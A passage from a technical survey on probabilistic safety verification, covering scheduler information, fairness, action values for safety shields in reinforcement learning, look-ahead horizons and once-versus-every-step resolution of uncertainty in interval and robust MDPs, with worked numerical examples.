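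The order in which components run can also reveal hidden information. If component X runs before Y when a hidden coin toss lands heads and after Y when it lands tails, anyone who sees the order can infer the result. Giro and D'Argenio therefore define strongly distributed schedulers, which also restrict the choice of order. Schedulers in this class may need both memory and randomisation to attain the worst case.

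This problem is especially serious in the analysis of information leakage, which asks how much an observer can learn about a secret. A standard test case is the dining cryptographers protocol, in which three cryptographers want to find out whether one of them paid for dinner without revealing who it was. Each pair shares a coin toss, so each cryptographer sees two coins. Those who didn't pay announce whether their two coins agree, and a cryptographer who paid announces the opposite. An odd number of "different" announcements means that one of them paid, but the announcements don't reveal who. A fully informed scheduler can reveal the payer by always letting them speak first. There is therefore a leak in the worst case over all schedulers, even though the protocol is sound if the real speaking order doesn't depend on who paid.

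Andrés (2011), in *Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems*, calls full-information scheduling a well-known problem in distributed anonymity protocols. He restricts the analysis to "admissible" schedulers, defines several forms of anonymity for attackers of different power, and applies his proof technique to the dining cryptographers.

### What the restriction costs

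V_max takes polynomial time to compute when the scheduler is fully informed. Giro and D'Argenio prove that no algorithm can compute the maximum over distributed schedulers, or even approximate it to within a given margin δ. They state this for every δ > 0, but it can't hold for δ > 0.5, because the constant answer 0.5 is always within that margin. The result does hold for δ < 0.5, so no algorithm can guarantee a smaller error than always answering 0.5, whatever the model.

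The proof uses probabilistic finite automata, which read a word letter by letter and move at random, with probabilities that depend on the letter. Madani, Hanks and Condon showed in 2003 that no algorithm can always tell whether such a machine accepts some word with a probability close to 1 or accepts every word with a probability close to 0. Giro and D'Argenio turn the machine into a system with two components. One makes the random moves, and the other picks the letters without access to the machine's state. Since the second component receives no information during the run, each of its deterministic schedulers is a fixed word. The highest probability of reaching the accepting state is therefore the highest probability with which the machine accepts any word. Randomising over words doesn't raise this maximum, by the same averaging argument as before. An algorithm that approximated the maximum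 over distributed schedulers would therefore solve the problem that Madani, Hanks and Condon proved unsolvable.

A fully informed scheduler avoids this difficulty because it needs only one action per state, which leaves finitely many candidates. For a scheduler that can't see the state, there is no general limit on how long the best sequence of choices may be. No algorithm can decide for every model whether the maximum lies below a required threshold such as 0.01, but the answer for a particular model may still be easy to find, as it is for the coin.

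Further restrictions or weaker demands make the problem solvable again:

- De Alfaro gives an algorithm for partial-information policies that are also memoryless, but the problem is NP-hard, so no fast general method is likely to exist. Its answer may also be too low for an opponent with a memory.
- Calin, Crouzen and colleagues (2010), in *Time-Bounded Reachability in Distributed Input/Output Interactive Probabilistic Chains*, compute the probability of reaching a target before a deadline under strongly distributed schedulers. They treat the scheduler's decisions as unknown parameters.
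- Giro and D'Argenio, in *On the verification of Probabilistic I/O Automata with unspecified rates*, compute an upper bound on the maximum for a related class of models where the maximum itself is out of reach.

The proof doesn't carry over directly to the minimum probability, and Giro and D'Argenio left that case open. *An algorithmic approximation of the infimum reachability probability for Probabilistic Finite Automata* (2010) later gave a method for approximating the minimum in the kind of machine used in the proof. The minimum is less useful for safety, because a guarantee against a badly informed opponent depends on the maximum.

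### Fairness

Fairness constraints exclude schedulers that neglect an option for ever. *Fair Termination for Parameterized Probabilistic Concurrent Systems* (2017) uses two forms. Let A mean that an option is available and B that the scheduler takes it, with ◇ for "eventually" and □ for "always":

weak fairness: ◇□A ⇒ □◇B

strong fairness: □◇A ⇒ □◇B

Under weak fairness, the scheduler must take an option infinitely often if the option stays available from some point on. Under strong fairness, it must do so even if the option keeps disappearing and coming back. Process fairness requires every process to run infinitely often. The evaluator then computes probabilities over fair schedulers only.

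In the task model with waiting, the lowest probability of success is 0, because the system can wait for ever. If fairness requires the system to start eventually, the minimum rises to 0.5, which a scheduler reaches by using the risky procedure and stopping after a failure. If fairness also requires a reset after each failure, the minimum rises to 1, because the system keeps trying until it succeeds and each attempt works with probability at least 0.3.

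Fairness of this kind can raise the lowest harm probability but doesn't lower the highest. In Parker's MDP, V_min rises from 0 to 0.5 if the run must eventually toss the coin, while V_max stays at 0.5. In general, a scheduler can follow the most harmful plan for any finite number of steps before behaving fairly. Suppose a car crashes with probability 0.01 at each step until its brake program runs. A fair scheduler must eventually run the program, but it can wait 500 steps, by which time the probability of a crash is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.993. Longer delays bring this probability arbitrarily close to 1.

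The constraint can lower the worst case only if it includes a time limit. If the brake program must run at least once in every ten steps, at most nine steps can pass before it does, and the highest crash probability falls to 1 − 0.99⁹, or about 0.086. *Bounded Fairness for Probabilistic Distributed Algorithms* brings such constraints to MDPs and recommends them for networks of nearly identical devices, such as sensors. The limit must come from evidence about the real system, such as its operating system's specification.

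Fairness is also a poor substitute for probabilities. A scheduler that alternates heads and tails for ever is fair, because it takes both options infinitely often, but it never produces two heads in a row. A coin with a fixed probability of heads strictly between 0 and 1 eventually produces two heads in a row with probability 1. If two heads in a row were the bad event, replacing the coin with a fair scheduler could lower the probability of harm from 1 to 0. *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains* (2019) reports that verification researchers had known since the 1980s that simple fairness conditions don't capture random behaviour.

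### Pessimism and valid bounds

Worst-case bounds over all schedulers are valid for realistic schedulers, but they are often criticised as too pessimistic because the worst scheduler may use information that no real component has. Giro, D'Argenio and Ferrer Fioriti make both points in *Partial Order Reduction for Probabilistic Systems*, about components that don't share all their information. Leaving out unrealistic schedulers can only narrow the range from V_min to V_max, just as fixing a policy does. If V_max is at most 0.01, no realistic scheduler can exceed 0.01, and nobody has to work out which schedulers are realistic. If V_max is above the limit, the system may still be safe. In the coin example, V_max = 1 is a valid but uninformative upper bound on the true value of 1/2.

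When that happens, an evaluator can check whether the scheduler that attains V_max depends on hidden information. If it does, the evaluator can change the model to exclude that behaviour and compute the maximum again. *Distributed probabilistic input/output automata* (Giro, D'Argenio and Ferrer Fioriti, 2014) describes a refinement technique that uses such counterexamples and standard model checking to tighten the bounds.

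Restricting the scheduler can make a safety bound too low if the real scheduler has information that the model hides. The bound of 1/2 for the hidden coin holds only if the scheduler can't learn the result. If the result leaks through a delay or a noise that the model leaves out, the true probability of harm can be as high as 1. The bound over all schedulers would still be valid because it doesn't depend on the coin being hidden. This is a good reason to accept the more pessimistic bound for a system that faces a capable opponent.

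V_min is a valid lower bound on harm, but an agent with limited sensors may be unable to attain it. Suppose the agent has to place the hazard and its goal is to keep it off its own path. If the coin lands before the hazard is placed, V_min is 0, because a fully informed scheduler always picks the other side. An agent that can't see the coin causes harm with probability 1/2 whatever it does. A designer who took V_min as the risk of the best available policy would be relying on a policy the agent can't carry out.

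## Judging a first action by what may follow it

V_min and V_max describe a state before anyone has chosen an action. A shield, or a human supervisor who approves an agent's actions one at a time, has to evaluate a particular action before the agent takes it. Often the action itself is harmless and the danger comes later. Its harm probability depends on later choices that the model leaves open, so any evaluation of the action includes an assumption about those choices.

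### Three values for the same action

As in the Bellman equations, the harm probability after an action is an average over the next states. Each assumption about the later choices gives a different average:

Q_min(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · V_min(s′), if all later choices are the safest

Q_max(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · V_max(s′), if all later choices are the most harmful

Q_π(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · V_π(s′), if the policy π makes all later choices

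Here V_π(s′) is the harm probability from s′ under π. (If π has a memory, V_π also depends on the path so far.)

If π tosses a fair coin at each choice, its harm probability from s1 is 0.145, so Alpha's Q_π is 0.1 + 0.9 · 0.145 = 0.2305. Replacing 0.145 with V_min(s1) = 0.1 or V_max(s1) = 0.19 gives Alpha's Q_min or Q_max, respectively. Beta always leads to s1, so it has the same values as s1.

| State | Action | Q_min | Q_π for the fair coin | Q_max |
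|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | alpha | 0.19 | 0.2305 | 0.271 |
| s0 | beta | 0.1 | 0.145 | 0.19 |
| s1 | gamma | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| s1 | delta | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The three values agree in s1 because no choices remain after that state. In s0, the outer columns repeat the values obtained when the environment picks delta or gamma in s1. When both the agent and the environment still have choices to make, an evaluator can instead average the game values of the states an action leads to.

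Beta is safer than alpha in every column, but in other models the ranking depends on the assumption about later actions. Suppose a robot can take a walkway beside a stairwell or a longer corridor. Careful driving on the walkway is safe and careless driving ends in a fall, while the corridor has a fixed harm probability of 0.05. The walkway's harm probability is 0 under Q_min and 1 under Q_max, so it ranks as safer than the corridor under Q_min and less safe under Q_max. If the robot's policy drives carelessly on the walkway with probability q, the walkway's Q_π is q, so the walkway is safer only if q is below 0.05.

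A low Q_min therefore means that a safe continuation exists, not that the agent will take it. A robot that always drives carelessly will certainly fall from the walkway, yet the walkway's Q_min is 0 because the robot's policy doesn't appear in the formula.

Reinforcement learning also uses the letter Q, usually for rewards. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler, Pranger and colleagues, 2022) uses two kinds of action value. The agent learns a Q-function, which under a given policy is the expected discounted reward from taking an action and then following that policy. The shield rates the same action by the highest probability of staying safe for a fixed number of steps, which assumes the safest later choices. Q_π is the Q-function we get from a reward of 1 for entering a bad state and no discounting. With discounting, it would no longer be a probability. With a discount factor of 0.9,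 harm after 20 steps would count for only 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12.

### Following the policy for one step or throughout

Suppose the fair-coin policy makes only the choice in s0. Heck and colleagues define Q_min and Q_max for random choices too, as averages over the actions that may result. For the coin in s0 this gives 0.5 · 0.19 + 0.5 · 0.1 = 0.145 if the choice in s1 is the safest, and 0.5 · 0.271 + 0.5 · 0.19 = 0.2305 if it is the most harmful. (The same numbers appear in the middle column of the table only because alpha then delta is exactly as dangerous as beta then gamma.)

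Neither number is the policy's harm probability, which is 0.18775, because the policy tosses a coin in s1 as well. An evaluator who reported 0.145 would understate the danger by almost a quarter. The gap closes as the policy makes more of the choices:

| Choices made by the policy | Harm probability if the rest are safest | Harm probability if the rest are most harmful |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.1 | 0.271 |
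| s0 | 0.145 | 0.2305 |
| s0 and s1 | 0.18775 | 0.18775 |

Let L_k be the probability of harm when the policy makes the first k choices and the safest scheduler makes the rest, and let U_k be the same probability with the most harmful scheduler. Letting the policy make one more choice can't lower L_k, because the policy's choice can't be safer than the safest scheduler's. Likewise, it can't raise U_k. The policy's own harm probability always lies between L_k and U_k.

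As k grows, L_k approaches the probability that the policy ever causes harm, even in models with loops. This is because L_k is at least the probability that the policy causes harm within k steps and at most the probability that it ever does, and the first approaches the second.

U_k may stay above the true harm probability however large k is. In Parker's MDP, where a run can stall or toss a coin and tails is bad, a policy that always stalls has a harm probability of 0. But U_k is 0.5 for every k, because the most harmful scheduler could still toss the coin after any number of stalls. U_k converges to the true value if the policy's runs are certain to end, either in a bad state or in a state from which no run can reach one.

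### Adding up the excess risk

The rise from L_k to L_{k+1} measures the harm that one more choice by the policy adds. The two quantities differ only in who makes the choice after k steps. If the run is in state s at that point, the difference is

excess(s) = Σ π(a | s) · Q_min(s, a) − V_min(s)

where the sum runs over all actions a. This excess risk is never negative, and it is 0 if the policy picks only the safest actions in s. We don't know in advance which state the run will be in after k steps, so L_{k+1} − L_k is the expected excess, with 0 for runs that have already reached a bad state. Since L_0 is V_min(s0) and L_k approaches the policy's harm probability, adding up all the rises gives

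harm probability of π = V_min(s0) + Σ over all steps k of the expected excess after k steps

For the fair-coin policy, the excess in s0 is 0.145 − 0.1 = 0.045. The excess in s1 is also 0.045, but a run reaches s1 with probability 0.5 · 0.9 + 0.5 · 1 = 0.95, so the choice in s1 contributes 0.95 · 0.045 = 0.04275. The sum is 0.1 + 0.045 + 0.04275 = 0.18775, as before.

The sum separates the harm that no policy could avoid, here 0.1, from the harm that particular choices add. Correcting only the choice in s0 would reduce the harm probability by slightly less than 0.045, because more runs would then reach s1. The sum also implies that a policy attains V_min exactly when its excess is 0 in every state it can reach. Small excesses can add up over a long run, so a hundred choices with an excess of 0.001 each can raise the harm probability by as much as 0.1.

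We can also start from V_max and subtract how much each choice reduces the harm probability compared with the most harmful choice. In the example this gives 0.271 − 0.0405 − 0.04275 = 0.18775. But this method can fail when a model has loops. A policy that stalls for ever in Parker's MDP never reduces V_max, because it could always still toss the coin, so this method would give it a harm probability of 0.5 instead of 0.

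Heck and colleagues use the same excess terms to monitor a running system. Their "incurred risk" adds up the excess along the path the system has followed, weighting each term by the probability of the path up to that point. Under the fair-coin policy, the incurred risk after the choice in s1 is 0.045 + 0.5 · 0.045 = 0.0675 if the run took beta, and 0.045 + 0.45 · 0.045 = 0.06525 if it took alpha and survived. The total excess over all paths is larger, at 0.08775. A monitor watching a single run doesn't observe what the agent would have done on the other path, so it can't compute the total unless it also knows the policy.

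### Why most shields assume the safest continuation

An evaluator with a finished policy can calculate Q_π, but designers of shields usually can't, because a shield often has to protect an agent that is still learning and whose later actions are not yet known. The designers therefore have to choose between assumptions such as those behind Q_min and Q_max.

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, judge an action by its safest continuation. They shield an agent that moves among others, such as Pac-Man among ghosts or a warehouse forklift among other forklifts. They estimate the others' movement probabilities from observation and put them into the model, so only the agent's choices are left open. The value of an action is the lowest probability of a safety violation that the agent can achieve from the state the action leads to. The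 shield blocks an action if this value is too high compared with that of the safest action.

Q_min also makes the computation easier. The shield never blocks the safest action, so the safest continuation stays available and, as Jansen and colleagues prove, the shield doesn't change the Q_min values. They can therefore compute the shield for each state separately. With Q_max, an action's value in one state depends on what the shield blocks in others. For example, if a shield blocks gamma in s1, alpha's Q_max falls from 0.271 to 0.19.

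Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices after a permitted action may still cause a violation with high probability. A more conservative shield, they write, would evaluate each action under the worst decisions in all later states and permit an action only if its value stays within a fixed limit. The limit would then hold whatever the agent did next. However, such a shield may restrict the agent too much, and in some states it may cause a deadlock by blocking every action.

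The three-state example shows the drawbacks of both tests. With a limit of 0.2, Q_min permits alpha and beta in s0, even though the agent could then take gamma after alpha, for a total harm probability of 0.271. Q_max blocks alpha, even for an agent that would take delta afterwards. With a limit of 0.15, Q_min still permits beta, while Q_max blocks both actions, although beta followed by delta has a harm probability of only 0.1.

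Even Q_min can be too low, because Jansen and colleagues save time by computing the risk of a collision with each of the other agents separately and then combining the results. The separate results may depend on different escape routes. Suppose Pac-Man can avoid one ghost only by going left and another only by going right. Each risk is 0, and so is the combined value, but one of the ghosts will certainly catch him.

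*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) applies the same assumption to whole tasks, such as driving down a corridor to the next junction. The shield computes each task's value before the agent reaches the place where it must choose. It averages over the positions the other agents may have reached by then, and it can repeat the computation when one of them makes a decision. For example, if another robot takes a dangerous turn with probability 0.2, and the agent's task has a harm probability of 0.5 in that case and 0 otherwise, the task's value is 0.1 beforehand. Once the other robot has decided, the value becomes either 0.5 or 0. A task whose value is already 0 stays at 0, because no sequence of decisions by the other agents makes it unsafe.

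Könighofer and colleagues call alternatives to this assumption "less optimistic". If the shield used the highest violation probability instead, it would block an action whenever some later behaviour could make a violation too likely, which would give stricter guarantees. For shields with a fixed limit, they avoid deadlocks by permitting the safest available action when none meets the limit.

Könighofer and colleagues also found a reason to doubt that agents will choose safely on their own. In most of their tests with a two-player version of Snake, agents trained with a shield learned less safe policies than agents trained without one. The researchers conclude that the shield should stay on after training.

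### When the probabilities are uncertain too

All the values so far require exact transition probabilities. If the probabilities come from limited data, the modeller can use an interval MDP, which gives a range for each probability. An action's value then depends on assumptions about both the probabilities and the later actions.

Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, combine the worst probabilities with the safest later actions. Written for harm, their definition becomes

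Q_robust(s, a) = max over permitted p of Σ p(s′) · V_robust(s′)

V_robust(s) = min over actions a of Q_robust(s, a)

where p ranges over the probability distributions for action a that fit the intervals. The paper itself states the mirror image, the probability that the agent reaches a target without first entering an unsafe state. A run that wanders about safely for ever therefore counts as a failure. An action is "θ-safe" if the probability of failure, calculated in this way, is below θ, and the shield permits only θ-safe actions.

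Galesloot and colleagues build the intervals from a fixed set of recorded runs so that, with a chosen confidence (90% in their experiments), the intervals contain all the true probabilities. If the intervals do contain them, every permitted action has some continuation whose true failure probability is at most θ. This guarantee doesn't cover the risk that the agent has already taken in the same run, which the shield ignores to keep the computation manageable.

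*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) uses the robust value while an agent is still collecting data, and compares it with an optimistic value. In terms of harm, the optimistic value takes the minimum over p instead of the maximum, so it uses the most favourable probabilities. In the paper's example, an action has a probability between 10% and 30% of leading to an unsafe state, and the application tolerates 20%. A robust shield blocks the action, while an optimistic shield permits it.

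The optimistic variant exists because a robust shield can block an action for lack of data. If the agent then never tries the action, it can't collect the data that might have shown that it was safe. The optimistic variant avoids this problem, but the agent may have to suffer some harm before the shield has enough data to identify an action as dangerous.

Both variants still assume the safest later actions. Suppose each risk of 0.1 in the three-state example is known only to lie between 0.05 and 0.15:

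| Later actions | Probabilities | alpha | beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| safest | most favourable (optimistic) | 0.0975 | 0.05 |
| safest | least favourable (robust) | 0.2775 | 0.15 |
| most harmful | least favourable | 0.386 | 0.2775 |

A robust shield with a limit of 0.2 would permit beta because its value is 0.15. If the agent then takes gamma, the harm probability can be as high as 0.2775. The shield is robust only to errors in the data, so it does not protect against the agent's later mistakes.

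### What a short look-ahead leaves out

Many shields consider only the next h steps. The safest-continuation value then becomes

Q_min(s, a, h) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · V_min(s′, h − 1)

where V_min(s′, n) is the lowest probability of reaching a bad state from s′ within n steps. Q_max(s, a, h) uses the highest probability instead. For s0 the values are:

| Look-ahead | Q_min of alpha | Q_min of beta | Q_max of alpha | Q_max of beta |
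|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 steps | 0.1 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.1 |
| 3 steps | 0.19 | 0.1 | 0.271 | 0.19 |

With a look-ahead of two steps, beta's Q_min is 0 because the unavoidable risk in s2 lies just beyond the horizon. Shortening the look-ahead can lower these values but never raise them. With a look-ahead of h steps, even Q_max is an upper bound only on harm within those steps, not over the whole run.

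The error matters most when an action removes the agent's last chance to avoid harm. Suppose a car needs five steps to stop and is heading for a wall. With a look-ahead of three steps, driving on has a Q_min of 0 until the wall is three steps away, and by then the car can't stop in time.

Jansen and colleagues nevertheless prefer a limited horizon. They point out that the probability of a violation is often 1 in the long run, and that errors in a learned model accumulate over time. If even the safest action carries a risk of 0.01 at every step, then over an infinite horizon Q_min is 1 for every action, however careful or reckless. Over ten steps, Q_min is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.10, if the first action is the safest one, and 1 − 0.8 · 0.99⁹, or about 0.27, if the first action has a risk of 0.2. A limited horizon also keeps the number of states manageable, because the model can leave out ghosts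 too far away to reach Pac-Man in time.

The Pac-Man shield had a horizon of ten steps, which was too short to keep Pac-Man from being encircled by three or four ghosts. He won only 7% of the games against three ghosts during training and none against four. Könighofer and colleagues recommend a horizon longer than the distance between any two neighbouring decision points. A horizon that long covers the whole task under consideration, but a trap may still lie beyond the next decision.

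Brorholt and colleagues trained agents with look-aheads of 6 to 200 steps in five small environments. In one, an agent collects rewards near a gravity well that can pull it in. The probability that the final policy had an unsafe run fell from 47.1% with 6 steps to 13.2% with 50 and 1.5% with 200. The average reward also fell, from 24.61 to 1.24, because the agent avoided the high-reward places close to the well. In an aircraft environment, where every run ends after 20 steps, look-aheads of 25 steps or more all gave the same result. In two other environments, look-ahead length made little difference to safety.

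In the last environment, the agent chooses between two roads, each 100 steps long. One is safe, and the other is more rewarding but risky. With look-aheads of up to 75 steps, the agent took the risky road and 40.1% of its runs were unsafe, the same as without a shield. With look-aheads of 100 steps or more, it took the safe road and 0.0% were unsafe. Brorholt and colleagues describe the danger as a risk of slipping at each step. If that risk were the same at every step, a 75-step look-ahead would have given a harm probability of about 0.32, far above the shield's limit of 0.05. Most of the danger is therefore probably near the end of the road, too far ahead for the shorter look-aheads to cover when the agent chose.

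## Choosing once at the start or again at every step

An interval such as "between 0.05 and 0.15" for a transition probability may describe one fixed number that nobody has measured exactly, such as the failure rate of a particular brake. Or the probability may vary within the interval during the run, as a road's grip does when rain comes and goes. The same ambiguity affects any open choice that comes up more than once in a run or influences several states. The two readings give the same range of harm probabilities in some models and widely different ranges in others.

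### Two ways to resolve the same choice

Let U be the set of all transition functions that the modeller considers possible. Once the policy is fixed, each member P of U turns the model into a Markov chain. Under once-and-for-all resolution, the environment picks one P from U before the run, and every step uses it. Under at-every-step resolution, the environment picks a new member of U at each step, and its pick may depend on the path so far. A path s0, s1, s2 then has the probability

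once-and-for-all: P(s0, s1) · P(s1, s2)

at-every-step: P₁(s0, s1) · P₂(s1, s2)

where P₁ and P₂ may differ.

Choosing once and choosing at every step have several names in the literature. *Reachability in Parametric Interval Markov Chains using Constraints* (Bart, Delahaye and colleagues, 2017) uses "once-and-for-all" and "at-every-step" for interval Markov chains, which have intervals instead of exact transition probabilities and no actions. *Satisfiability Bounds for ω-regular Properties in Interval-valued Markov Chains* (Dutreix and Coogan, 2018) uses "uncertain Markov chain" if the environment chooses once and interval MDP if it chooses at each step. For robust MDPs, which have a set of possible transition functions, the usual terms are static and dynamic uncertainty. The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) traces these terms to Iyengar (2005).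 Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) independently called the same two models time-stationary and time-varying.

An environment that can choose P at every step can also pick the same P each time. Choosing at every step therefore gives a maximum probability of harm at least as high, and a minimum at least as low, as choosing once at the start.

### A fault at one of two checkpoints

A robot passes checkpoint 1 and then checkpoint 2. One checkpoint has a hidden fault that causes harm with probability 0.4 when the robot passes, and the other is safe. U has two members, "fault at 1" and "fault at 2".

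| Fault at checkpoint 1 | Fault at checkpoint 2 | Harm probability | Possible if the choice is made |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | 0.4 | once or at every step |
| no | yes | 0.4 | once or at every step |
| yes | yes | 1 − 0.6² = 0.64 | only at every step |
| no | no | 0 | only at every step |

If the environment chooses the fault's location once, the harm probability is 0.4 wherever the fault is. If it chooses again at each checkpoint, it can pick "fault at 1" when the robot reaches checkpoint 1 and "fault at 2" when the robot reaches checkpoint 2, as if the fault had moved. The harm probability then ranges from 0 to 0.64. The error grows with the number of checkpoints. With ten checkpoints and one fault, the true value is still 0.4, but choosing at every step gives a maximum of 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.994.

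A modeller can remove the error by adding a first step in which the environment picks the location of the fault and the state records it. Checkpoint 2 then becomes two states, one with the fault and one without, each with fixed transition probabilities. An ordinary model checker then returns 0.4 for both the minimum and the maximum. This works for evaluating a finished policy that ignores the recorded location. A designer searching for the best policy has the same problem as with the hidden coin, because the search may return a policy that uses the recorded location, which the real robot can't see.

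### A deadline

The robot passes each checkpoint only once, so the example doesn't cover repeated visits to a state. In another example, the environment picks one of two modes in state s. Mode a causes harm with probability 0.5 and otherwise ends the run safely. Mode b causes harm with probability 0.2 and otherwise returns the system to s.

Suppose only harm within two steps counts. If the mode is fixed, the probability of harm is 0.5 under a and 0.2 + 0.8 · 0.2 = 0.36 under b, so the maximum is 0.5. If the mode may change, the environment can use b first and then a, which raises the probability to 0.2 + 0.8 · 0.5 = 0.6. This order works better because b usually leaves a second chance to cause harm, and a is more likely than b to cause harm on the last step.

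For longer deadlines, the most harmful plan is to use b until one step is left and then switch to a:

| Steps allowed | Highest harm probability, fixed mode | Highest harm probability, changing mode |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.590 | 0.744 |
| 10 | 0.893 | 0.933 |
| no limit | 1 | 1 |

The gap is widest at three steps and then closes. With no deadline, mode b alone causes harm with probability 1, because it keeps returning to s until harm occurs, so switching modes cannot make harm more likely.

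In *Multi-objective Robust Strategy Synthesis for Interval Markov Decision Processes*, Hahn, Hashemi and colleagues (2017) compute policies for requirements that may include a step limit. Their model lets the environment choose new probabilities at every step, depending on the path so far. If a probability is unknown but constant, the resulting upper bounds on harm are valid but can be too high.

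### Why the extremes agree when there is no deadline

Bart and colleagues prove that in an interval Markov chain, the lowest and highest probabilities of ever reaching a given set of states are the same whether the transition probabilities are chosen once at the start or again at every step. From any way of choosing at every step, they construct a single choice at the start that gives a probability at least as low or, for the maximum, at least as high.

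An at-every-step resolution can induce a Markov chain with several copies of the same original state, because the environment chose different probabilities on different visits. A state of the chain may also stand for several original states, so Bart and colleagues first split such states, which changes no probabilities. To find a once-and-for-all resolution that is at least as harmful, we take all copies of one state and keep the one with the highest harm probability. We redirect every transition into the other copies to the one we kept, then delete the others. We repeat this for every state that has several copies. Each round removes at least one state, so the process ends with a single copy of each, and therefore one fixed distribution per state.

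It remains to show that merging can't lower the harm probability. Let p be the harm probability from the copy we keep, before merging. From there, let x be the probability of reaching a bad state before any copy of the same original state, and let r be the probability of reaching one of these copies first. None of them has a harm probability above p, so

p ≤ x + r · p

After merging, every one of these visits leads back to the kept copy, whose new harm probability p′ satisfies p′ = x + r · p′. Hence

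p′ = x / (1 − r) ≥ p

For the minimum, we keep the copy with the lowest harm probability, and the inequality reverses. If copies tie for the highest value, we must keep one with x above 0. Otherwise, merging could create an endless loop, like the stalling action in Parker's MDP.

Suppose we remove the deadline from the deadline example, and the environment uses mode b on the first visit to s and mode a on the second. The first copy of s has a harm probability of 0.2 + 0.8 · 0.5 = 0.6, and the second has 0.5. If we keep the first copy, x is 0.2 and r is 0.8, so the harm probability rises to 0.2 / (1 − 0.8) = 1. If we keep the second, the harm probability is 0.5, which is the minimum.

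The argument fails when there is a deadline, because a copy's harm probability then also depends on how many steps are left. Mode b is more harmful with two steps left and mode a is more harmful with one, so no single copy is the right one to keep.

The theorem is closely related to the earlier result that one fixed action per state attains V_min and V_max. *Probabilistic Timed Automata with One Clock and Initialised Clock-Dependent Probabilities* (Sproston, 2020) defines the at-every-step reading of an interval Markov chain as an MDP in which every permitted distribution is an action. Choosing once then means choosing one action per state. The earlier result still holds with infinitely many actions because the average over the next states is always highest at a corner of the permitted set, and closed intervals give a set with finitely many corners.

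Choosing once and choosing at every step must give the same minimum and maximum harm probability, but the values in between can differ. Suppose that at each step an agent enters a bad state with a probability between 0 and 0.5, and otherwise stays where it is. If this step probability is fixed, the harm probability is 0 when the step probability is 0, and 1 otherwise. If the step probability can change, it can be 0.5 on the first step and 0 from then on, which gives a harm probability of 0.5, and other sequences produce every value from 0 to 1. An evaluator who summarised the range by its midpoint would report 0.5, which no fixed step probability can produce.

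### Independence between states

The agreement theorem assumes rectangularity, which means that the environment's choice in one state never restricts its choice in another. A set U is (s,a)-rectangular if it contains every combination of the distributions it permits for individual state-action pairs. It is s-rectangular if the choices in different states are independent but the distributions for different actions in the same state may depend on each other.

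Suilen and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that chooses between actions a and b in one state and has a single action in another. The unknown probabilities are x for a, y for b, and z for the action in the other state.

| Constraints | Type of set |
|---|---|
| x, y and z each between 0.1 and 0.9 | (s,a)-rectangular |
| x between 0.1 and 0.4, y = 2x, z between 0.1 and 0.9 | s-rectangular |
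| x between 0.1 and 0.4, y = 2x, z = x | not rectangular |

The hidden fault's two possibilities don't form a rectangular set, because a fault at checkpoint 1 rules out a fault at checkpoint 2. The smallest rectangular set containing both has all four combinations in the checkpoint table. With that set, the harm probability would range from 0 to 0.64 even if the environment chose once at the start. The gap in that example therefore comes from the dependence between the checkpoints. The timing of the choice matters only because a single choice at the start enforces that dependence.

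A deadline also makes choices depend on each other. To compute the probability of harm within two steps, a model checker treats "s with two steps left" and "s with one step left" as different states, but a fixed mode has to be the same in both. The deadline example has a loop and a finite horizon, and its maximum changes from 0.5 to 0.6, although Suilen and colleagues write that the distinction between static and dynamic uncertainty matters only in models with loops and an infinite horizon.

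Dependence is common because one physical quantity often affects many transitions. *Probabilistic Bisimulations for PCTL Model Checking of Interval MDPs* (Hashemi, Hatefi and Krčál, 2014) describes a network of sensors that send data over an unreliable channel. The probability p of losing a message is known only to lie in an interval. It appears throughout the model, and an interval MDP treats each appearance as a separate unknown.

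Suppose a controller sends two messages, "close the guard" and then "start the machine", and each is lost with probability p, where p lies between 0.1 and 0.3. Harm follows if the first message is lost and the second arrives. If both messages share one p, the probability of harm is p · (1 − p), which ranges from 0.09 to 0.21. If the environment can choose a separate loss probability for each message, the range is 0.07 to 0.27. The maximum comes from choosing 0.3 for the first message and 0.1 for the second (0.3 · 0.9), and the minimum from the reverse (0.1 · 0.7).

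If instead harm follows whenever at least one message gets lost, both methods give a range from 0.19 to 0.51. The worst choice for each message is p = 0.3, and a shared p can take that value. An evaluator can check whether the computed worst case uses the same value of a shared quantity everywhere. If it does, ignoring the dependence has not raised the maximum. If it uses a high value in one place and a low one in another, the bound may be too pessimistic.

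Winkler, Junges and colleagues (2019), in *On the Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, make the same complaint about interval models in general. In such a model, the chance that a coin lands heads may depend on the contents of an agent's memory, which they call unrealistic. Parametric MDPs avoid this by using formulas with shared unknowns, such as p and 1 − p, for transition probabilities. If the policy is fixed, the harm probability is a function of these unknowns. This function is a polynomial, like p · (1 − p) above, if the model has no loops. In general, it is a ratio of polynomials as long as the unknowns don't set any transition's probability to zero. PRISM and Storm both support this kind of analysis.

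Shared unknowns make the computation harder. Winkler and colleagues report that for a Markov chain with a fixed number of unknowns, a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether some values of the unknowns bring the probability of reaching a target to a given threshold. If the number of unknowns may grow with the model, the problem is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, which is at least NP-hard. Bart and colleagues tested a prototype on models with intervals whose endpoints contain shared unknowns. It solved a reachability problem on a circuit model with 252 states and five unknowns in about 32 seconds, but exceeded its ten-minute limit on a version with 930 states and seven unknowns.

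### What robust MDP theory adds

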